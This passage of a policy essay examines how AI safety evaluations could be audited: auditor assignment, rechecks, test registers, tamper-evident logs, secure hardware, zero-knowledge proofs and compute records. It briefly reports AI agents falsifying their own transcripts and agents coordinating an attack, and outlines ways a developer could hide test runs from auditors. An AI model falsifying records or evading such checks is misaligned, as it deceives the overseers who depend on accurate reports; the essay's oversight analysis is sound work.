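That finding complicates the criticism that SB 53 protects employees from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause. The requirement may deter some honest evaluators from reporting, but it should also reduce false reports. An AI company could reduce the burden on honest employees by letting them check the full test records before deciding whether to report.

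The stakes in these experiments were hypothetical or small, while a real whistleblower can lose a career. The experiments therefore give better evidence about whether rewards and protection encourage or discourage reporting than about how many AI employees would report.

### Who should choose an AI company's auditor

Under Illinois law, an AI company still chooses and pays its auditor, and the White House accord also lets the company choose. A state could copy Gujarat by assigning auditors itself and paying them from a fund that every large developer pays into. Companies could then no longer pick a lenient auditor, and auditors would not need to please a company to get their next job.

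In every other audit market that Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited company hired its auditor. Their evidence that assigning auditors can work is strong, but it comes from one state and one kind of test.

The lack of qualified auditors is probably the most serious practical objection. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. An opinion article in The Korea Times about the Illinois law argues that no comparable profession exists for AI. Large accounting firms can check a company against stated controls, but their methods do not yet incorporate knowledge of advanced models. Specialist laboratories have that knowledge, but they test models and do not certify compliance, and many have research relationships with the companies. The article's writers also object that Illinois requires no licence and has no board to discipline bad auditors. They founded an AI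 assurance company and would benefit from a larger profession, but the shortage they describe is real.

They go further and say that the law forbids those research relationships, but the law forbids financial interests, and an unpaid research project is not obviously one. A strict reading would exclude some of the few people who can judge a biological evaluation.

Suppose six organisations are qualified to audit a company, but three have done business with it and one is fully booked. The state can then choose between only two. Drawing one of them at random is less effective than drawing from a larger pool, but it is still better than letting the company choose, because the company could always pick the more lenient one.

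Companies can also object that a public body might give a stranger access to their most valuable secrets. The state could address much of this concern by clearing a panel of auditors in advance and letting a company challenge an auditor for a stated reason, such as work for a direct competitor. An official would have to rule on each challenge, or companies would use challenges to remove strict auditors. Illinois already lets a company keep its sensitive records on its premises during the audit.

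Changing auditors often would waste expertise. METR needed three visits to OpenAI to understand the records of one incident. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year when an auditor needs a lot of time to learn about a client. Three-year assignments might be reasonable for AI, with auditors banned from other paid work for the company during the assignment and for some time afterwards. Without the ban, a company could still offer a lucrative consulting contract to an auditor it had not chosen.

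A public body can make bad choices too. Officials might favour undemanding auditors to keep a large employer in the state, or set the fee so low that no competent auditor applies. A random draw from a published list would limit favouritism in individual cases, but officials would still decide who gets on the list. In Gujarat's experiment, auditors received almost twice what plants had been paying, because the old price did not cover an honest audit.

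On balance, the case for assigning auditors to compulsory AI audits is good, provided that someone also rechecks their work. Companies could still invite other evaluators of their choice. Rechecks alone would be easier to introduce while auditors are scarce, but auditors would still depend on the companies for their next contract.

### What a spot check of an AI evaluation would look like

An engineer can measure smoke from the same chimney ten days later and expect a similar reading. Some AI tests are nearly as repeatable. If the company has kept the exact model, prompts, settings and scoring rules, a second team can rerun an automated test in hours, mainly for the cost of the computing.

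The results will still vary by chance. Suppose an auditor confirms a company's claim that its model gave harmful instructions in 12 of 200 attempts. If a second team gets 18, the difference could easily be due to chance, but a result of 40 would almost certainly have another cause. The researchers in Gujarat averaged the differences over many readings because a plant's emissions vary too. A regulator could likewise judge an AI auditor on dozens of rechecks and disregard small differences in any one of them.

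A trial with human novices is much harder to repeat, because it may take weeks and the original participants have already learned from it. The second team could instead check the records by contacting a random sample of participants to confirm that they took part, and by asking new experts to grade the recorded work without telling them who had used the model. These checks would expose invented or badly graded results, but not a trial whose tasks were too easy or too hard to show whether the model helped.

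The conclusion that a model's safeguards reduce the risk enough is the least definite part of an evaluation, because two careful teams can read the same evidence and disagree. A recheck of that conclusion can establish whether the auditor saw the important evidence and reported it fairly, but it can't provide a correct answer to compare with the auditor's.

A public body might recheck a fifth of the factual claims in each audit report, as Gujarat did with its readings, along with any that looked suspicious. A second team would arrive unannounced and confirm that it had the same version of the model that the auditor examined. It would rerun automated tests, check the records of human trials and compare a sample of raw transcripts with the summary. Auditors whose reports differed greatly from the second team's findings without explanation would get fewer assignments or lose their registration.

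A bonus for accuracy could also work for the automated tests. Illinois bans fees that depend on an audit's findings, but this bonus would depend on whether the findings matched a second measurement, regardless of whether they were good or bad for the company. Extending the bonus to expert opinions would be a mistake, because it would pay auditors for guessing what the second team was likely to think.

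The second team also has to be independent of the auditors. In Gujarat, the rechecks were done by engineering colleges, whose rules kept them from competing for the same audits. Government testing institutes could do the rechecks for AI, since they don't depend on audit fees. Duflo and colleagues warn that people who do rechecks might start colluding with auditors after a few years, and the risk is greater in a field where most of the experts know one another.

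Gujarat's engineers knew where every chimney was, but a team rechecking AI evaluations would still need a complete list of the tests.

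## Test registers and technical proof that results are complete

Medicine has a nearly complete list of tests. A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of all its mid- and late-stage trials, and the agency sees the plans before the trials begin. Researchers can therefore compare the results the FDA received with those published in journals and count how many are missing.

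### Antidepressant trials

*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner and colleagues, 2008) made this comparison for 12 antidepressants. The FDA's files held 74 trials with 12,564 patients. Judging by the journals, 94% of the trials had succeeded, but the FDA counted only 51% as successes. The published articles also made the drugs look 32% more effective overall than the FDA's data did. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison, under the same title, for 30 trials of four newer drugs.

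| Trials, by the FDA's verdict | Published accurately | Published as more favourable | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older drugs: 38 favourable | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Older drugs: 36 unfavourable or questionable | 3 | 11 | 22 |
| Newer drugs: 15 favourable | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Newer drugs: 15 unfavourable | 7 | 2 | 6 |

Almost all the missing results were unfavourable, but the 2008 study could not establish whether companies had withheld them or journals had rejected them. An AI company publishes its own system cards, so journal rejection cannot explain why a result is missing from them.

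Even an accurately reported trial can have a misleading summary. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy of treatments* covers 105 depression trials, including the original 74. The published articles on 15 unfavourable trials did not present the main result as favourable, but five still had abstracts concluding that the treatment worked.

Reporting of unfavourable trials improved from about one in ten for the older drugs to nearly half for the newer ones. In 2005 leading journals began to refuse trials that had not been registered in advance, and in 2007 Congress required sponsors to register many trials and post the results. Turner and colleagues think these rules probably played a major part, but lawsuits and bad publicity over antidepressants may have had a similar effect. The newer group is also small, and one drug accounts for five of its six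 unpublished trials.

*Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* compares trials covered by the 2007 law with earlier ones, for drugs that treat neurological and psychiatric conditions. The share with results on the public register rose from 10% to 100%. Before the law, 10 of 29 unfavourable trials went unpublished, compared with none of six afterwards. Six trials are too few to prove that the law led to more unfavourable trials being published, but the rise in posted results is hard to explain without it.

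### Registers without enforcement

Those trials supported applications to the FDA, so their sponsors had a strong reason to satisfy the agency. Compliance is much worse across all the trials the law covers. Sponsors normally have a year to post results on the register, ClinicalTrials.gov, and the FDA can fine them more than $10,000 a day if they don't. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, identified 4,209 trials whose results were due by September 2019. Sponsors had posted results for 64% of them, and on time for 41%. Companies did better than universities, and the US government's own trials had the worst record, with 31% on time.

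In 2026 the FDA estimated that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the law still had no results on the register. It wrote to more than 2,200 companies and researchers, asking them to comply voluntarily. Its *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page listed only eight formal notices and no fines.

A legal duty to report results seems to help even when it isn't enforced. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* found results on the register for 46% of 1,091 trials, and contrasts this with 77% for trials under a federal mandate. The two groups differ in other ways, so the gap is only a rough guide to the law's effect.

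Researchers can also register a trial and then change what they measure. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015, and found undeclared differences between the planned and reported outcomes in 58. The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58, and the journals published 23. Two of the five journals rejected every letter, although all five had endorsed the reporting standard that the trials broke.

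COMPare covered only a few weeks of publications, but the problem is widespread. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) pooled earlier research and estimated that 29% to 37% of studies had a discrepancy in a primary outcome, the main thing a study sets out to measure. Some of these studies may have disclosed the change. In a trial cited in the review, journals sent peer reviewers the registered plan, but this had no detectable effect. Giving reviewers the plan is evidently not enough, and they may also need an explicit duty to compare it with the article.

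People who check only the latest version of a register entry can miss earlier changes. *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials* examined 292 trials at German university hospitals and found that 55% had changed a primary outcome after starting. In 23% of all the trials, the change was major. In 14% of all the trials, the researchers had edited the register and the latest entry matched the published article, so comparing only those two documents would not have revealed the change.

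An AI test register should keep every dated version and make a named body responsible for comparing them with the system card. Goldacre's team took one to seven hours to check each clinical trial. A system card contains many more results than a typical trial report, but with a few developers each releasing several major models a year, a regulator would have only dozens of comparisons to make.

### Private tests on an AI leaderboard

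The best-documented selective reporting in AI concerns general quality, not safety. Chatbot Arena ranks models by users' votes between two anonymous answers to the same question. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that companies could test several unreleased variants of a model there and publish only the best one's score. The paper counted 27 private variants that Meta tested between January and March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 that Google tested in the same period.

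The researchers also submitted one model twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between the two entries. Two versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, and nine models ranked between them. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and had questioned the operators about how often they showed its models.

Arena, the organisation behind the leaderboard, replied that any developer may test as many variants as Arena's system can handle. It said that the two scores for the identical model were within the margin of error, and that picking the best of many variants adds only about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. It expects that advantage to disappear as new votes come in. Arena also objected to a simulation in the paper that suggests much larger gains, because the researchers chose arbitrarily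 how much the variants differed. The simulation deserves little weight because the paper summarises it inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another.

Arena is right that chance could explain the gap between the identical models, but a company that is allowed to publish the higher of two scores benefits from chance. Later votes correct a lucky score on the leaderboard. A biology test in a system card has no later votes, so a lucky score stands unless someone repeats the test.

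The September 2025 *Leaderboard Policy* of LMArena (also called Arena) marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until the model has enough new votes. The operators still send private results only to the developer, so readers can't see how many variants the developer tried. Singh and colleagues had recommended publishing the results for every variant and limiting each developer to about three private variants at a time.

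### Comparing safety frameworks with system cards

An outsider could apply the Goldacre team's method to safety results by checking a company's framework against its system cards. The closest example is the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, whose seven reviewers graded the companies' frameworks and, separately, the risk assessments the companies had carried out.

| Company | Safety framework | Risk assessment carried out |
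|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B− | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ |
| Meta | C− | D+ |
| xAI | D | D− |

Anthropic, Meta and xAI scored slightly lower on their testing than on their promises, but the scores are averages of expert opinion and the differences are small. A count of promised tests that never appeared in a system card would be more useful. The reviewers identified one clear gap at xAI, which had published no data on whether its models could automate AI research.

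Vague frameworks make such a count difficult. The index notes that some lack numerical thresholds, and nobody can check whether a company has kept a promise of "appropriate evaluations". Companies also rewrite their frameworks. According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause development on their own if they approached a danger limit. As with the German trials, a reader who compared a system card only with the latest framework would miss these changes.

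### Fixing a test plan in advance

A company may have good reasons not to publish its test plan, because rivals could copy the tests and anyone who trained a model on the questions would make the tests useless. The company can instead publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the plan, a short string of characters that free software can compute from a file of any length. The same file always produces the same string, changing a single comma produces a completely different one, and nobody can reconstruct a long document from the string.

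The company posts the plan's fingerprint on a public register before testing begins. Later it gives the plan to an auditor, who runs the same software on it and checks that the result matches the posted fingerprint. This takes seconds and costs almost nothing.

A match proves that the plan existed in exactly that form when the company posted the fingerprint. If the plan called for five runs, the company can't later claim that it intended only one. A good plan would also specify when the company may discard a run, for example if more than 5% of the questions crash. Otherwise a researcher who dislikes a score can still look for a fault in the test to justify discarding the run.

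The fingerprint does not prove that the company followed the plan, or that it had only one. A company could post fingerprints of ten plans and reveal the one that suited its results. To prevent this, the register could accept only one numbered plan per model, with dated amendments, and require the company to show the auditor the plan and every amendment.

### Logs that nobody can quietly rewrite

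The same fingerprints can protect a log of test runs. Each entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it. If someone deletes run 41, the fingerprint in run 42 no longer matches the entry before it, and correcting it creates the same mismatch in run 43. The company could still rebuild the log from run 41 onwards, so it also has to send the latest fingerprint to an outsider, perhaps every night. After that, comparing the log with the outsider's copy will expose any change to earlier entries.

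Web browsers have relied for years on public logs of this kind to catch falsely issued security certificates, so the method is mature. Such a log makes an auditor's random sampling much more useful, because a company can't remove the bad runs after it learns of the audit.

A tamper-evident log proves that nobody changed an entry after the outsider received its fingerprint, but not that the entry was true or that every run got an entry. The software that starts a test should write the first entry automatically, before any score exists, so that abandoned runs are recorded too. The log also has to be out of reach of the models under test. OpenAI's agents falsified some of their own transcripts in 2026, and if such a transcript went into the log, its fingerprint would match the false version.

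### Running the test in protected hardware

Some computers have a sealed area whose memory even the machine's owner cannot read. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) used one to test a model without the company seeing the questions or the auditor seeing the model's weights. Both sides send their material encrypted. The sealed area decrypts it, runs the test and posts the result to a public log with fingerprints of the model, the test software and the questions. The hardware signs this record with a secret key. Users can later check that the model answering them is the one that was tested.

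The prototype ran an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on Amazon's cloud. At the prices in the paper, processing 100,000 tokens (pieces of text somewhat shorter than a word) cost $5.80, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on an ordinary graphics processor. The paper's figure of 21.7 times compares two unprotected set-ups, so it leaves out the cost of the sealed area.

At those rates, the protected version would cost $29 instead of 60 cents for a test with 500 questions and 1,000-token answers. That difference hardly matters, but the test would take about 75 hours instead of 41 minutes. Tests in which an AI agent works for hours produce far more text. Schnabl and colleagues expect newer graphics processors with built-in protection to reduce the overhead to about five times. The largest models need several processors at once, and when they wrote, that protection did not extend across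 them.

To fit the model into the sealed area, the team had to compress it by storing its weights less precisely. The compressed version answered 51.4% of questions correctly on a general-knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the full version. In a test of dangerous abilities, an auditor could therefore get a reassuring score from a model weaker than the one on sale.

If the hardware is sound, the signed record proves what score a particular model got on a particular test. The hardware's maker also has to be trustworthy, and in this case the maker is Amazon, which develops AI models itself. Several makers' hardware could run the same test independently, but then a flaw in any one of them could leak the company's secrets. The log would reveal any bad result from inside the sealed area, but it would not stop a company from practising on similar tests outside and using the sealed area only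 when it expected to pass.

### Proving a score without revealing the model

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, apply the idea to evaluation results, so that an auditor can trust a score without seeing the weights or relying on special hardware. Their procedure has four steps:

1. The auditor decides how to score the model and which scores are acceptable.
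2. The company publishes a cryptographic commitment to the model's weights. Like a fingerprint, it commits the company to one exact version without revealing it.
3. The auditor then chooses the test questions and sends them to the company.
4. The company runs the test and returns the score with a proof, which the auditor checks by computer.

The order of the second and third steps matters most. The company has to freeze its model before it sees the questions, so it can't tune the model to them the way Volkswagen could tune its cars to a published speed pattern.

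With 512-token inputs, producing a proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking a proof took less than half a second. The team measured the main operations separately, so a complete proof may take longer. If the time kept rising in proportion to model size, a proof for a model with a trillion parameters would take nearly three hours for one such input. This extrapolation is crude, and companies rarely publish their models' sizes, but it suggests that the method isn't ready for a long evaluation of a leading model.

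The proof also works only when the scoring rule is a calculation on the model's output, such as how likely the model is to refuse a list of harmful requests. It cannot cover an expert's judgment of whether an answer would help someone make a weapon. The proof applies only to the committed model, so someone still has to check that the company released that version.

Protected hardware and zero-knowledge proofs both establish that a reported result is accurate, but a company could use them to prove one good score and still withhold four bad ones. To find the withheld scores, an auditor needs a record that the company did not write.

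### Comparing the log with computing records

Computing records are the most promising candidate for technical proof that results are complete, because every automated test uses processors. Brundage and colleagues recommend letting auditors see how a company allocates its computing power.

A developer registers a plan for 60 tests of a new model, with three runs of each. Its software logs every run and sends the log's latest fingerprint to a regulator each night. After the release, an auditor finds 184 runs in the log: the 180 planned runs and four repeats after crashes. The auditor then gets records directly from the cloud provider for the computers the developer rented for testing. They show 10,000 processor-hours (one processor working for 10,000 hours, or many sharing the work). The logged runs account for 9,200 of those hours, which leaves 800 unexplained.

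The developer says that the machines stood idle for 350 of those hours, and the provider's activity records match this account. Error messages show that another 210 hours went to jobs that crashed before the logging software started. Four jobs on a single weekend used the last 240 hours, and all four loaded the new model. An engineer explains that these were biology tests with web search switched on, which the plan did not include. The model crossed the developer's danger threshold in three of the four.

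The developer could argue that this was exploratory work. It may be right, but the directors and the regulator should hear about the result and judge that for themselves.

The 8% discrepancy leaves 800 hours unaccounted for, enough for 16 runs at the logged average of 50 hours each. Even if the auditor had accounted for 99% of the time, the remaining 100 hours would have been enough for two average runs or dozens of short ones. An auditor should therefore decide how large a discrepancy to ignore based on how long the shortest important test takes, rather than by choosing a percentage.

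A dishonest developer could also exaggerate the length of the runs it logged. Adding less than five hours to each of the 184 entries would have accounted for all 800 hours. The auditor can guard against this by getting start and finish times from the provider, or by rerunning a few tests to see how long they take.

### What the records would still miss

The auditor in the example looked only at computers rented for testing. A researcher could run the same test on computers meant for training, through a contractor, or through the company's ordinary product, where the questions would be mixed in with customers' traffic. Checking all of a company's computing would not help much, because a company with 100,000 processors uses 72 million processor-hours in a 30-day month, and 800 is about a thousandth of 1% of that. Logging every time someone loads an unreleased model would be more useful, because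 nobody can test the model without loading it. But once staff begin to use the model in their daily work, a few extra questions would be easy to hide. Trials with human volunteers may use hardly any computing, so auditors would have to look for payments and contracts.

Test records can be complete even when the testing was weak. In 2024, Anthropic's testers failed to let a model reason in writing. A complete log would have shown every run but given no sign that the model could have done better. A registered plan can set a minimum number of attempts and list the tools the model should have, which would prevent careless omissions. It would do less to stop a company from making the plan easy on purpose. To detect that, a second team needs to try to get better performance from the same model. If it quickly succeeds, the original testers need to explain why they did not.

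Tests that nobody planned are the hardest to deal with. A drug company can't avoid its main trials, because the FDA won't approve the drug without them. American law does not make the release of an AI model depend on passing any particular safety test, so a company can leave a test out of its plan if it fears a bad result. Its register and log would then be complete and accurate but contain no results on the danger that test would have measured. A reporting rule therefore needs to come with a list of compulsory tests.

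Safety researchers often find problems by trying something odd on an unreleased model, and registration could also discourage this if every idea needed a form. The American reporting rules for drug trials exempt the earliest phase, and AI rules could similarly exempt exploratory tests. Companies would register the tests that inform a release decision, and software would log everything else automatically. If an unregistered experiment crossed a danger threshold, the company would still have to report it. Someone would also need to keep the compulsory list up to date, since a list from early 2025 would probably not have included a test of whether hundreds of agents could find one another on a message board and plan an attack.
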